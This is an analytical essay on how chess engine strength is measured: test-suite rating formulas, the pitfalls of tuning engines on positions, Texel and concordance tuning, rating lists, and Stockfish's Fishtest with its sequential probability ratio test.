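Goette wondered why Chessmaster was so weak in positional play, and how relevant the test could be when the program's true rating was at least 100 points higher. Chessmaster and Hiarcs have very different subscores but almost identical totals because Louguet chose 14 positional positions, 12 tactical ones and 9 endgames. He chose this mix because he thought that other tests gave tactics too much weight and that positional moves are much more common in a game. Kaufman similarly complained that his own earlier set overrated "stupid, fast" programs. But the fact that positional moves are common doesn't mean they decide games, and a different mix would have put either Chessmaster or Hiarcs clearly ahead.

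Chris Carson (1999), in *Re: CM6 and the relevance of LCTII*, answered that most suites are good for the machine on which their designers calibrated them. Away from that machine, the time limits may no longer give an accurate rating. Carson preferred a formula that he attributed to Kaufman,

R = 2930 − 200 log(T)

where T is the total solution time. Carson didn't specify the base of the logarithm or the unit of time. Base 10 seems the likely one, because halving T then adds 60 points, while base 2 would add an implausible 200. The unit shifts everybody's rating by the same amount, 356 points between seconds and minutes, so the 2930 is meaningless without it.

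Bernhard Bauer (1999) pointed out in reply that T may become infinite, because an engine may never solve one of the positions. Its rating would then be minus infinity, unless the tester imposed a time limit. Bauer proposed a formula without this problem:

Melo = base + range × average of 1 / (1 + t / t₀)

Here t is the time for each position and t₀ is a reference time. With t₀ at 300 seconds, an instant solution counts as 1, a solution after five minutes as ½ and a failure as 0. If the base were 1900 and the range 1000, an engine with one result of each kind on a three-position suite would get 2400. Bauer defined Melo as the "meaningless elo number". The name is fair, because whoever runs the test can produce any rating by choosing the base and the range. Only calibration against games could make the number meaningful, and Carson himself advised buying a program based on its results in games.

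### Faster computers

A program's suite rating should rise on a faster computer because the program plays better. Lang and Smith cite experiments in which each doubling of Belle's speed added 40 to 100 rating points, so a good formula should add a similar amount for each doubling.

In at least one case, LCT II gave a plausible estimate of how much a program gained from faster hardware, even though the programmer thought the ratings were too high. Christophe Théron's program Chess Tiger had a rating of 2530 on one processor, and Théron (1998) calculated in *Chess Tiger on LCT2* that it would get about 2590, a gain of 60 points, on another that ran it exactly twice as fast. He guessed that the program deserved between 2400 and 2500 against other programs on the faster machine.

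The same rule stops working once the positions become easy. BBChess 1.0 found 16 of its 19 solutions in under ten seconds and could not get any more points for those. Halving all its times would have added only 5 points, unless the extra speed also let it solve new positions. Similarly, DarkThought's 27 solutions on BT-2630 took 407 seconds altogether, so halving those times would have added only 7 points. Extra speed could have a large effect on a slower program's rating. On the predecessor of BT-2630, Kerrigan listed ratings of 2160, 2330 and 2402 for the engine Stobor on three processors.

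Kaufman's formula avoids part of this difficulty by using a logarithm, so that halving every solution time adds 60 points whatever the starting point. The Scheidl test of 2002, which Schubert also lists, does the same. Unsolved positions remain a problem, because if the tester assigns them a fixed time, that part of the total does not shrink when the computer gets faster.

Carson's remedy was to choose positions that the ten leading commercial programs would need one to three minutes to solve, on average, on a 300 MHz Pentium II. That would have worked for a while, but a position that took two minutes on that machine would take 15 seconds on one eight times as fast.

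BT-2630 included harder positions to prepare for faster machines. According to Whittington, most of its seven new positions were beyond every program of the time and were meant for the next generation. An engine that missed all seven could score at most 2420, however quickly it solved the rest.

### How far to trust the number

Whittington also said that the designers had picked the BT positions to make the results match the Swedish list of the time. This makes a close match less impressive, because a designer with many candidate positions and only a few rated programs can easily overfit the selection to those programs.

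The published formulas also gave programmers a reason to care about individual positions. Whittington told the newsgroup that some Austrian testers had found a program that apparently recognised BT positions. When they swapped the colours, which should make no difference to an engine, the program failed many positions it had solved before. Ed Schröder said the program was his, Rebel. He said the cause was an early learning feature, like those in other programs, and rejected the suggestion that he had manipulated three or four positions to fool customers. Under the BT-2630 rule, recognising four positions could raise a program's rating by up to 120 points.

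Errors in the answers could have a similar effect, since each LCT II position is worth up to 30 points. In *LCT II EPD test suite*, Corbit (1999) doubted some of the listed moves and had an engine, Crafty, analyse them for about eight hours each, alongside the alternatives Crafty preferred.

Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, suggested in Kerrigan's thread that readers compare Crafty's rating from the CCR test with its rating from a match against Genius. He said the two ratings would differ significantly.

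A typical error of 80 points, like Nielsen's, is small enough to rank engines that differ greatly in strength, but often too large to rank close ones. If the errors for two engines are independent and follow a bell curve, the error in the difference between their ratings is typically about 113 points. The suite will then rank the pair correctly more than 99% of the time if one engine is really 300 points stronger, but only about two times in three if the real gap is 50 points.

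A rough estimate of strength was still useful to a buyer or a magazine. LCT II takes less than six hours, and Louguet argued that it could indicate a new program's strength within days of its release, while the Swedish list would need months. One contributor to Kerrigan's thread, who had a BT result of 2290, thought it was better to say "between 2200 and 2400".

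## Engines tuned to solve positions, and why they lost games

A programmer needs a more precise measure than the rough rating that could satisfy a magazine, because the programmer has to know whether today's version of an engine is better than yesterday's. Don Dailey and Larry Kaufman, who wrote Socrates II, used test positions to find out, and Lang and Smith credit them with inventing the method. As Lang and Smith describe it, the programmer takes a set of positions that the program can already solve and assumes that the faster it solves them, the stronger it is. The programmer then adjusts the rules that decide which lines the search follows furthest, and keeps the settings that cut the time.

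Solving time is a finer measure than the number of positions solved. A program may solve all 50 positions in a set both before and after a change, but take 570 seconds in total instead of 600.

Socrates II won the North American computer championship, which Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1993* dates to 14–17 February 1993. It scored 4½ points out of five in a field of twelve programs. According to Kuszmaul's *1993 ACM International Computer Chess Championship (with corrections)* (1993), it ran on a PC and examined about 8,000 positions a second. Cray Blitz, which came second, ran on a supercomputer and examined a million positions a second, but only drew with Socrates II.

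So a program tuned on test positions could be very good. Five games are too few to show much more than that. By the Elo formula, 4½ out of 5 puts a program 382 points above its average opponent, and 4 out of 5 puts it 241 points above, so half a point changes the estimate by 141 points. The tournament also didn't compare Socrates II with a copy that lacked this tuning, so its success may have come from something else in the program.

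The method's assumption is safe when a program gets faster at everything. On a faster processor, for example, it solves the positions sooner and also wins more games. But Dailey and Kaufman were adjusting a selective search, which can save time by skipping moves that matter in other positions. H. G. Muller raised a similar problem after the programmer lauriet (2020), in *Poor mans testing process please*, proposed judging changes by how quickly the engine reached a given depth. Muller replied that pruning more side branches cuts that time but also makes the engine weaker at the same depth.

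### A bug that solved more positions

Matthew Lai ran into an extreme case of this while writing an engine called Giraffe. He was testing its search on tactical suites before he had started on the evaluation function. The account is in *More details from test suites*, a thread he started on the programmers' forum TalkChess. The thread has no date, but its post numbers place it a few days after another thread of 11 September 2014.

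The bug was in *futility pruning*, which skips a move near the end of a line if the side to move is too far behind for that move to help. Lai had forgotten to reverse the sign of the material score, so the engine could treat a side that was a rook up as a rook down. Lai called the result "pretty much random pruning", and the number of solved positions went "way up".

Lai put the loss of playing strength at 500 Elo or more. A player 500 points below the opponent should score about 5 points in 100 games. According to Lai, skipping moves let the engine search deeper in the same time, so it found more solutions by luck than it lost through blunders.

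Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, replied that several years of tuning for more solutions had been "largely wasted effort", though not entirely futile. The number of positions solved had correlated poorly with results in games.

These are programmers' reports, not controlled studies. Lai gave no solution counts or match result to support the figure of 500, and Dart gave no numbers. Lai's bug is still informative because the score rose even though the bug contained no information about the answers and nobody was trying to raise the score. Benn and Kopec had suspected programmers of deliberately tuning to a published test.

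In *Tuning search parameters*, a thread started by McDermid, a contributor recalled that the developer of the engine Mantissa had collected positions from its games against itself where it had missed the only good move, as confirmed by several other engines. The developer then tuned Mantissa to find as many of these moves as possible, but it became no stronger. The contributor thought there had been several hundred thousand positions, but was not sure. Another contributor recalled a study that had moderate success with a method like Dailey and Kaufman's. It used several thousand tactical positions and counted how many positions the engine searched before finding each solution. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes match results.

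Richard Delorme, another engine author, told lauriet that test suites are "very inaccurate" and good only for a five-minute check for big bugs, though such a check would have missed Lai's bug.

### What the score leaves out

Lai thought the main problem was that a suite scores all wrong moves the same. Suppose a position has five legal moves, worth 300, 5, 5, 0 and −500 hundredths of a pawn. The first wins a knight and the last loses a rook. An engine that plays the second move has missed a chance, while one that plays the last has probably lost the game, but both get zero. A change that turns missed chances into blunders therefore doesn't lower the engine's score on the suite.

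Lai gave the example of a change that solves 20 more positions out of 200 but blunders in 10 more. The change raises the suite score by ten percentage points, but its effect in a game depends on how often the engine blunders in ordinary positions, which the suite does not measure.

Suppose that a game lasts 40 moves and that one of the 40 positions resembles a test position. In that position, the change adds a 10% chance of finding the winning move and a 5% chance of a blunder. Suppose also that the other 39 positions are much easier, so that the added chance of a blunder in each is only 0.5%. Per game, the change then adds

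- 0.10 winning moves
- 0.05 + 39 × 0.005 = 0.245 blunders

If each winning move gains half a point and each blunder loses half a point, the engine scores about 0.07 points less per game, a loss of about 50 Elo against an opponent that used to be its equal. For the engine to break even, the change could add no more than one blunder in about 780 ordinary moves.

A low rate of blunders also matters more in a game than on a list of separate positions. If an engine blunders with probability p on each move, its chance of playing n moves without a blunder is

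(1 − p)ⁿ

An engine that blunders on 0.5% of its moves has an 82% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder. At 1.5%, the chance is 55%. On 200 ordinary positions, the first engine would blunder once on average and the second three times, a difference that could easily be luck. The 82% and 55% figures assume that blunders are independent, but an engine in a difficult position may face several hard moves in a row. Opponents also sometimes fail to punish a blunder. These complications change the percentages, but an engine still has many chances to go wrong in a game.

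The choice of positions makes this worse. A tactical suite contains positions where a surprising move works, so an engine that favours sacrifices will usually be right, even though most sacrifices in games just lose a piece. Dart added that many suites have solutions a shallow search can't find, which favours engines that search deeply and skip many moves. Lang and Smith tried to correct for this by including some positions with a tempting mistake, where any other move earned the point. IQ6's compiler had removed such positions.

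Mantissa's positions came from its own games, but they were also a biased selection. Mantissa had got them all wrong, so its score could only go up. The set included none of the positions it had handled correctly, where a change might make it play worse.

Dart objected mainly to the size of suites. An engine may visit billions of positions during a game, and a suite of a few hundred is a tiny sample of them. Chance also affects the score. Karger (2025), in *CCET*, quotes a tester who found a large margin of error even when comparing runs of the same engine with the same settings.

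A suite also doesn't test how an engine uses its clock. In a game, the engine has to divide limited time among its moves, and it can think during the opponent's turn. On a suite, the tester usually sets the same limit for each position. CRoberson, in *Need STS data*, argued that no suite could guarantee an accurate prediction of strength without testing these things. CRoberson also thought the gap could help catch a few people who had copied somebody else's engine and then spoiled its time management to hide the copying.

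### Five hundred ordinary positions

To fix this, Lai scored every legal move in 500 random positions from a database of games, using at most one position from each game. Stockfish spent 30 seconds on each move to give it a value. An engine's penalty for a position is the value of the best move minus the value of the move it chose. In the five-move example above, the penalty is 295 for a quiet miss and 800 for losing the rook. Lai decided against adding tactical positions because they would probably encourage risky pruning.

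Lai then gave seven engines a tenth of a second per position. Penalties are in hundredths of a pawn.

| Engine | Average penalty | Best move chosen | Penalty above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 25.3 | 305 | 14 |
| RobboLito | 31.0 | 287 | 18 |
| Crafty | 31.3 | 263 | 20 |
| Greko | 45.7 | 245 | 32 |
| Diablo | 50.0 | 242 | 30 |
| Brainless | 61.0 | 212 | 47 |
| Giraffe | 64.5 | 198 | 46 |

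The bottom two were Lai's own engines. Lai rated Brainless at about 2200 and Giraffe at about 2000, so the test ranked them correctly. Lai noted that Stockfish had an advantage because it had supplied the answers.

Ranking the seven engines by how many best moves they found gives the same order as ranking them by average penalty, so on ordinary positions the old all-or-nothing scoring would have ranked them just as well. But these are different engines, and comparing two versions of one engine is harder. Lai expected the version with the pruning bug to do very badly on the new test, but did not report trying it.

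The average penalty is also sensitive to a few large errors. Stockfish had six penalties above 750, which account for more than a third of its total. Its lead over RobboLito amounts to three or four errors of that size. Some large errors might not matter in a game, since an engine that drops from nine pawns ahead to four ahead gets a penalty of 500 but will probably still win.

Another contributor to the thread, who wrote the engine Andscacs, had done something similar by accepting every move within a fifth of a pawn of the best. The developer wanted pruning settings that made the engine faster with as little loss of strength as possible.

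### Partial credit in the Strategic Test Suite

By then, many programmers were using the Strategic Test Suite, which gave credit for more than one move in each position. Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan started it in 2008. jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)* lists the suite's 15 themes, such as knight outposts, king activity and avoiding pointless exchanges, with 100 positions for each. According to rebel13.nl (2022), strong engines graded the four best moves in each position on a scale up to 10. In one example, two rook captures earn 10 and 9 points, and two knight moves earn 7 and 2. An engine that picks the second capture gets 9 points, whereas an older suite would have given it none.

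Users found that scores on this suite roughly tracked playing strength. Natarajan told CRoberson that the correlation was surprisingly close, but that the suite tested only strategy and could not replace an Elo rating. A programmer in Lai's thread ran 1,000 of the positions at half a second each and found that the scores matched strength reasonably well, but not well enough to judge small changes. rebel13.nl calls the rating lists people made from the suite "not bad", but not as good as the real ones.

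*New Giraffe* (matthewlai, 2016) quotes a tester, Laskos, who checked suite scores directly against game results for a later version of Giraffe and an engine called LittleThought. Giraffe scored 803 to LittleThought's 766 on the Strategic Test Suite and was 15 Elo stronger in 1,000 games. On a suite of 400 endgames it scored 238 to LittleThought's 258, and it was 80 Elo weaker in 1,000 games that started from endgames. Both times, the engine with the higher suite score was also stronger in the games. The 80 Elo difference is far too large to be luck, but the 15 Elo difference and both suite differences are only about one and a half times their standard errors.

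The suite still graded good moves but not bad ones, which was the fault Lai most wanted to fix. A passive move and one that threw away the queen both scored zero.

The suite also seriously underrated at least one very strong engine. jomega tested three engines with a program that converts their scores on the suite into ratings, at about 45 rating points per percentage point. Stockfish 14 scored 84.7% and got a rating of 3530. Komodo scored 81.4% and got 3382, while Lc0, which evaluates positions with a neural network, scored 61.8% and got only 2507. Delorme described Lc0 as notorious for doing poorly on this suite but "incredibly strong at playing games".

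The time limit may be part of the problem. jomega later gave Stockfish three seconds per position, almost 40 times the normal allowance, so the first run had allowed less than a tenth of a second. According to rebel13.nl, several engines do badly with so little time. A low score could therefore reflect how an engine performs in a very short search more than its strategic skill.

With three seconds, Stockfish still missed the top-scoring move in 220 of the 1,500 positions, and in 67 of those it chose a move that earned no points. Errors in the answer key may explain some of these misses. The best engines of 2022 were about 500 Elo stronger than the ones that had graded the moves in 2008, and rebel13.nl had the whole suite analysed again. In one of the site's examples, the entry still lists one bishop move as the best but gives it 8 points and a different bishop move 10.

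### Tuning on ordinary positions

Some programmers stopped tuning engines to pick the right move and instead tuned the evaluation function on large numbers of ordinary positions. Early results suggested that matching moves was a poor goal. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, cite Marsland's finding that tuning a program to rank the recommended move fairly high helped, but forcing it to prefer that move over all others was counterproductive. The Deep Thought team tuned their machine on the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games and concluded that choosing the grandmaster's move more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better.

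Gomboc and colleagues used the verdicts of human annotators, who had marked positions on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The aim was for the engine to put positions in the same order. If n is the number of pairs of positions, S⁺ the number that the engine and the annotators order the same way and S⁻ the number that they order in opposite ways, the agreement is

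τ = (S⁺ − S⁻) / n

Three positions make three pairs. If the engine agrees with the annotators on two pairs and disagrees on one, τ is 1/3. Gomboc and colleagues first checked that τ rises when an engine searches deeper, since deeper search is known to improve play. On 649,698 positions, τ rose at every step, from 0.21 at a depth of one half-move to 0.64 at ten.

They then set 11 weights in the engine Crafty to arbitrary values and tuned them to raise τ on a random sample of 32,768 positions. In 400-game matches against normal Crafty, the altered version scored 2% before tuning, 35% after 200 rounds and 51% after 300. The tuning used no games, yet it recovered the strength Crafty's author had reached through years of tuning by hand.

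More tuning did not help. The score was 45% after 500 rounds and 50% after 600, though τ kept rising slowly. The dip might be chance, but a second experiment had a clearer problem. When Gomboc and colleagues started from Crafty's normal weights, the tuning gave heavy weight to the safety of the engine's own king and none to the safety of the opponent's. From round 75 on, the engine scored between 34% and 47% in matches of 60 games.

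They traced this to the mix of positions. The annotators had marked about 155,000 positions as decisive for White but only 38,000 as slightly better for Black, so the tuning could raise τ by getting common verdicts right even when that made it worse on rare ones. When they used equal numbers of positions for each verdict and each side to move, the strange king-safety weights disappeared. The tuned engine then played about as well as normal Crafty, but no better.

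Peter Österlund's method for the engine Texel replaces the annotators with the results of games. Österlund (2014), in *Texel's Tuning Method*, starts with 64,000 fast games that Texel has played against itself. These supply about 8.8 million positions, each labelled R = 1 if White went on to win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won. The engine gives each position a score s in hundredths of a pawn, after a short search that mainly plays out captures. A formula turns this into an expected result:

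σ(s) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Ks/400))

Österlund chose K = 1.13 to fit Texel's existing scores. The tuning then adjusts about 400 weights to minimize the average of (R − σ(s))². If White is a pawn ahead, s is 100 and σ is about 0.66. The squared error is 0.12 if White wins, 0.02 if the game is drawn and 0.43 if White loses. No single position has a right answer, and changing a weight improves the fit only if it reduces the average error.

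In matches of 32,000 games, Österlund measured gains that added up to 99.6 Elo. The largest gain, 39.4 Elo, came from putting back positions that Österlund had removed as noise. These were positions that the short search scored very differently from the full search in the game. Österlund concluded that the tuning should include such positions because an engine has to deal with them all the time.

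Fitting the average makes an evaluation less accurate in unusual positions. Texel ended up with a penalty of more than a pawn for a white queen on b7 in the middlegame. Österlund guessed that a queen on that square has usually just taken a "poisoned" pawn and is about to let the opponent win material back. A queen that goes there for a better reason gets the same penalty.

Texel's tuning method did not work for everybody. In *test positions for texel tuning*, from September 2015, Zurichess programmer brtzsnr reported gaining at most 2 Elo after a month of trying. Zurichess' *Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* still lists Zurichess among several engines that have used the method successfully, but adds that nobody knows which positions work best. Thomas Petzke reported a clearer failure in Gobbato's thread *Tune cut margins with Texel/gaviota tuning method*. The tuning found weights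 with a smaller error than the old ones, which Petzke had tuned by playing games. The engine played slightly worse with the new weights, and the difference was "beyond statistical doubt".

### Which tests fail

Small samples and all-or-nothing scoring make a position test worse, but neither explains the failures by itself. Mantissa's developer apparently had a very large sample. In the puzzle-training experiment of 2026, the network got better even at new puzzles and still played worse. Marcel van Kervinck, another contributor to Gobbato's thread, used all-or-nothing scoring to tune a search, counting how often a five-second search chose the same move as a five-minute search on about 100,000 randomised positions. Van Kervinck preferred this to minimising the evaluation error, which had worked poorly, but did not report how much strength the tuning added.

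The worst failures came from tests made up of positions chosen because a surprising move won or because the engine had already gone wrong there. On such a test, a change to the engine gets credit for every new solution, but most of the damage it does is in positions the test leaves out. Österlund and van Kervinck used positions that nobody had chosen for having a brilliant move.

A representative set of positions can still mislead if the score leaves out something that matters in games, such as speed. Another programmer in Gobbato's thread pointed out that tuning pruning to minimise the average error at a fixed depth would switch pruning off, because any pruning adds some error, and the engine would become far too slow. A tactical suite has the opposite fault, since it rewards the extra depth that pruning allows but barely penalises the blunders. Van Kervinck's test partly avoids both faults,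 because it has a time limit and a blunder can reduce the number of moves the engine matches.

Petzke's result is harder to explain this way. The tuning used game results, as Österlund's did, and reduced the error it was meant to reduce. Petzke had to play games with the new weights to find out that they were worse.

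## Deciding by games, from rating lists to Stockfish's test network

Petzke could settle the question with games because playing enough of them had become practical by then, which it wasn't when the first test suites appeared. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose ratings the suite designers tried to match, started its list in 1984 and kept to slow tournament time limits. As late as 2019, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019), each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and another hour for the next 20, so a 60-move game could last six hours.

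Detecting a gain of 5 Elo, or δ = 0.0072 points per game, takes about 19,000 games if none ends in a draw. If about half end in draws, the standard deviation σ of a single result falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the gain equals two standard errors (2σ/√n) when the number of games is

n = (2σ/δ)² = (0.70/0.0072)² ≈ 9,500

At six hours a game, one pair of computers would need about six and a half years. Even then, a version that really is 5 Elo stronger would show a lead of less than two standard errors half the time.

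### Rating lists

The Swedish list didn't need such precision, because it compared finished products that often differed by much more than 5 points. It also rated each program together with the machine it ran on. The top rating rose by 1,942 points from 1984 to 2020, but the 1984 leader ran on a 4 MHz processor and the 2020 leader ran on eight cores at 3.6 GHz, so the rise doesn't show how much the programs themselves improved.

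Slow games also kept the samples small. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates the neural-network engine Lc0, the first program to pass 3600, at 3610 after 297 games. The margin of error for that many games is roughly 28 points either way, and Lc0 led the previous version tested by 39 points. The list ended that December.

Two newer groups, Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT) and Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), play faster games and far more of them. Schüle (2026) counted 2,138,734 games on CEGT's main list in April 2026. CCRL (2026) had 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs on its blitz list alone. CCRL's testers measure each computer's speed with Stockfish 10 and adjust the time limit to match, so that results from different computers are comparable. They usually play 30 games between any two engines and avoid pairs more than about 400 points apart, a gap at which the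 favourite should already score 91%.

These lists rank released engines well, but they are too imprecise for an engine's developers. In February 2026, Schüle gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612, plus or minus 11, after 2,800 games. A developer testing a one-line change may be looking for a gain of one or two points.

### How Fishtest decides

Stockfish's developers have used a network called Fishtest since 2013 to decide which changes to accept. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Gary Linscott wrote it, and Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's original developers, announced it in May 2013. Volunteers run a program on their computers that plays games between the current Stockfish and a proposed new version. By 2023, tests could run on tens of thousands of processor cores, and by November 2026 the network had played more than 10.3 billion games.

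Most of these games are very fast. Each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in a short test, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in a long test. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, a short game occupies one core for about 30 seconds and a long game for about three minutes, so 9,500 short games take one core about 79 hours.

Fishtest also saves games by not fixing their number in advance. In a fixed match, a hopeless change uses as many games as a promising one. But a tester can't simply stop when the score looks good, because even a worthless change will almost always be ahead at some point. Fishtest therefore uses the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), whose stopping rule accounts for this.

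The tester starts with two hypotheses about the rating difference between the new version and the old. Under H₀ it is one value, such as 0 Elo, and under H₁ a higher one, such as 5. As the results come in, the program computes the log-likelihood ratio

LLR = ln [ P(results if H₁ is true) / P(results if H₀ is true) ]

The LLR starts at zero, rises with good results and falls with bad ones. The change passes if the LLR reaches the upper limit and fails if it reaches the lower limit. Until then, the games continue. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94.

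Suppose there are no draws. With hypotheses of 0 and 5 Elo, each win adds 0.0143 to the LLR and each loss subtracts 0.0145. After 10,000 games, the new version passes if it has about 276 more wins than losses, and fails if it has about 133 more losses than wins. The margin for failing is smaller because an even score fits 0 Elo better than 5.

If half the games end in draws and the true gain is either 0 or 5 Elo, this test takes about 12,500 games on average, compared with about 25,600 for a fixed match with the same error rates. It would need about 4,600 games for a change worth 10 Elo, and about 20,500 for one worth 2.5 Elo, which is halfway between the two hypotheses. When the developers of the engine Komodo tested a search of eight half-moves against one of seven, the test stopped after 273 games.

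A pass means the results fit H₁ much better than H₀. It doesn't give the size of the gain, as the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* points out.

### Pairs of games and the current limits

Strong engines draw most games that start from a level position, so Fishtest uses unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage. As in other engine matches, each engine plays every opening from both sides. If the favoured side wins both games, each engine gets one point, and the pair provides little evidence of which is stronger.

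Fishtest therefore counts pairs of games, which have five possible scores: 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. It also states its hypotheses in *normalised Elo*, which takes account of how much the results vary. If s is the average score per game, and σ the standard deviation per game after allowing for the pairing, then

normalised Elo = (800/ln 10) × (s − ½)/σ

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the expected length of a test then depends only on the two hypotheses, not on the openings or the share of draws. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the values Stockfish uses.

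| Type of change | Test | H₀ | H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to add strength | Short | 0 | 2 |
| Meant to add strength | Long | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification | Short and long | −1.75 | 0.25 |

A change meant to add strength has to pass the short test before it gets a long one. Simplifications, which remove code, only have to avoid making the engine noticeably weaker. By a standard approximation, a simplification with no effect on strength has about a 90% chance of passing each test.

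### One patch through the network

Stockfish keeps the results of earlier searches in a table so that it can reuse them. On 19 May 2026 the project adopted a patch by the contributor Dubslow that penalises certain entries. These entries hold only an upper or lower limit on a position's value and do not fit the range of values the search is considering. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) reproduces the test results.

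| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 434,784 | 81,018 |
| Wins | 111,417 | 20,558 |
| Losses | 110,528 | 20,154 |
| Draws | 212,839 | 40,306 |
| Final LLR | 2.93 | 2.95 |

In the short test, the new version won 889 more games than it lost, a gain of about 0.7 Elo with a margin of error of 0.5. In the long test, it gained about 1.7 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.1.

Pairing the games halved the number needed in this test. The short results have a standard deviation of 0.357 when treated as separate games, but an effective standard deviation of 0.253 when treated as pairs. The lower figure also means that 2 points of normalised Elo corresponded to only about 1 ordinary Elo point.

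The two tests used about 7,700 hours of computing, at 30 seconds for a short game and three minutes for a long one. That would take about 320 days on a single core, or about 46 minutes on ten thousand cores.

A change that gains no Elo has a 5% chance of passing the short test but only about one chance in 1,700 of passing both. Because the tests are so strict, Fishtest also rejects many useful changes. A change that gains half an Elo point will pass both tests less than one time in ten.

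Repeated attempts weaken this protection. Stockfish's developers allow about four or five tries at an idea, and if five versions are all worthless, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test. The long test reduces that chance to about 0.3%.

In a third test, at a much longer time limit, Stockfish without Dubslow's patch played against Stockfish with it. Removing the patch failed to show a gain, and the version without it scored about 0.7 Elo worse over 56,636 games. The margin of error was 1.2 Elo, so this test alone does not show that the patch helps at this time limit.

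People still have to check that the right code went into the test. Three minutes after adopting Dubslow's patch, the project removed another patch. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that the two test results cited for the removed patch came from different versions of the code.

Fishtest can also tune numerical settings by playing games, whereas Dailey and Kaufman used solution times. As Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes, the network plays two games between a version with the setting slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, then moves the setting a little towards the winner. The result of two games is nearly all luck, but the luck tends to cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. The tuned version still has to pass the ordinary tests.

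### Better measurement, more computers or more people

Stockfish gained about 120 Elo in the first twelve months of Fishtest and rose to the top of the major rating lists. In November 2026 it was rated about 3650 on CCRL's list for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes.

It is hard to say how much of this came from better measurement. Fishtest introduced a stricter rule for accepting changes, but it also brought in volunteers' computers and made it easier for new people to contribute. Nobody ran a second Stockfish project with the same people and computers but the old way of accepting changes.

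A simple calculation suggests that measurement mattered a lot. Suppose half of proposed changes gain 2 Elo and half lose 2, and a programmer tests each one over 1,000 games and keeps every change that scores above 50%. The standard error of each test is nearly 8 Elo, so the programmer keeps about 60% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones. Progress averages 0.2 Elo per proposal, compared with 1 Elo for somebody who could always tell good changes from bad. More contributors would supply more proposals, but the programmer would still lose four-fifths of the possible gain. The only way to lose less is to play more games, so in practice better measurement came with more computing power.

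Running the engine on a faster computer doesn't explain the gains Fishtest measures, because Fishtest gives both versions the same time on the same machine. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play evenly with it in short games, a difference due entirely to software.

Some of the software gains came from ideas that no testing method could have supplied. In very fast games, Stockfish 12 was between 174 and 217 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. The main change was a neural network for evaluating positions, based on work by programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess. Fishtest could only confirm that the network was better.

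### Where ratings from games mislead

An engine's measured gain depends on who tests it and how. Stockfish 18 is a good example.

| Source | Time per side | Openings | Gain over Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's announcement | not stated | not stated | up to 46 |
| Computer Chess Index | 8 s + 0.08 s per move | balanced | 31 |
| Computer Chess Index | 60 s + 0.6 s | balanced | 10 |
| Computer Chess Index | 144 s + 1.12 s | balanced | 27 |
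| Pohl | 30 min + 5 s | unbalanced | 29 |
| SCCT | not stated | "strong" | 3 |

The largest figure is from Stockfish's own release notes. Computer Chess Index (2026) and Pohl (2026) are independent testers, and SCCT (2026) is a hobbyist's list made up mainly of Stockfish versions. Pohl's ratings have margins of about 8 points and SCCT's have margins of 5, so chance explains some of the spread, but it can't easily explain the difference between 46 and 3.

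One possible reason is that Fishtest selects changes that work with its own openings and against the previous version of Stockfish. Stockfish's developers acknowledge that a change may do less well with different openings. They also warn that the estimated gains of accepted patches are too high on average, because a patch is more likely to pass when it has been lucky. The estimated gains of individual patches therefore usually add up to more than the total gain measured in a later match.

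But a smaller Elo gain doesn't necessarily mean that the improvement was specific to the test. In long games, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from balanced ones, mainly because of draws. With balanced openings, 62% of the game pairs ended level, compared with 15% with unbalanced ones.

Stockfish's developers also use a measure that ignores level pairs. If w₂ and w₁ are the numbers of pairs in which an engine scored 2 and 1½ points, and l₂ and l₁ the numbers in which it scored 0 and ½, then

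G = 100 × log₁₀[(2w₂ + w₁)/(2l₂ + l₁)]

By this measure, Stockfish 17's lead was 221 with the unbalanced openings and 205 with the balanced ones. Most of the apparent difference between 164 and 72 disappears, so there is little sign that the improvements worked only from particular openings.

Draws generally compress rating differences at the top level. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took over 90% of the decisive games, but the result implies a rating lead of only about 60 Elo. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390.

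Unbalanced openings spread the ratings out again, but they also change what the games measure. In Pohl's 27,000 games, White won 9,835 and Black won 40. Almost all the difference between the engines came from how often they won with a large advantage and how often they drew against one. Choosing such openings is a milder version of what test-suite compilers did when they chose positions that separated good programs from bad ones.

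The time limit matters too, and two ways of describing the same lead can give opposite answers about its effect. From short games to long ones, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 stayed at about 165 Elo with unbalanced openings and fell from 108 to 72 with balanced ones. But the extra time that Stockfish 14 needed to draw level rose from about six times to 16 times. (The 16 seems to be an extrapolation, because with eight times as long Stockfish 14 was still 46 Elo behind.)

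### One number for every opponent

The Elo formula gives each engine a single rating, whoever it plays. If engine A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 69% against C. But A might be good at exploiting B's weaknesses and have trouble with C. It could even happen that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which no set of ratings can represent.

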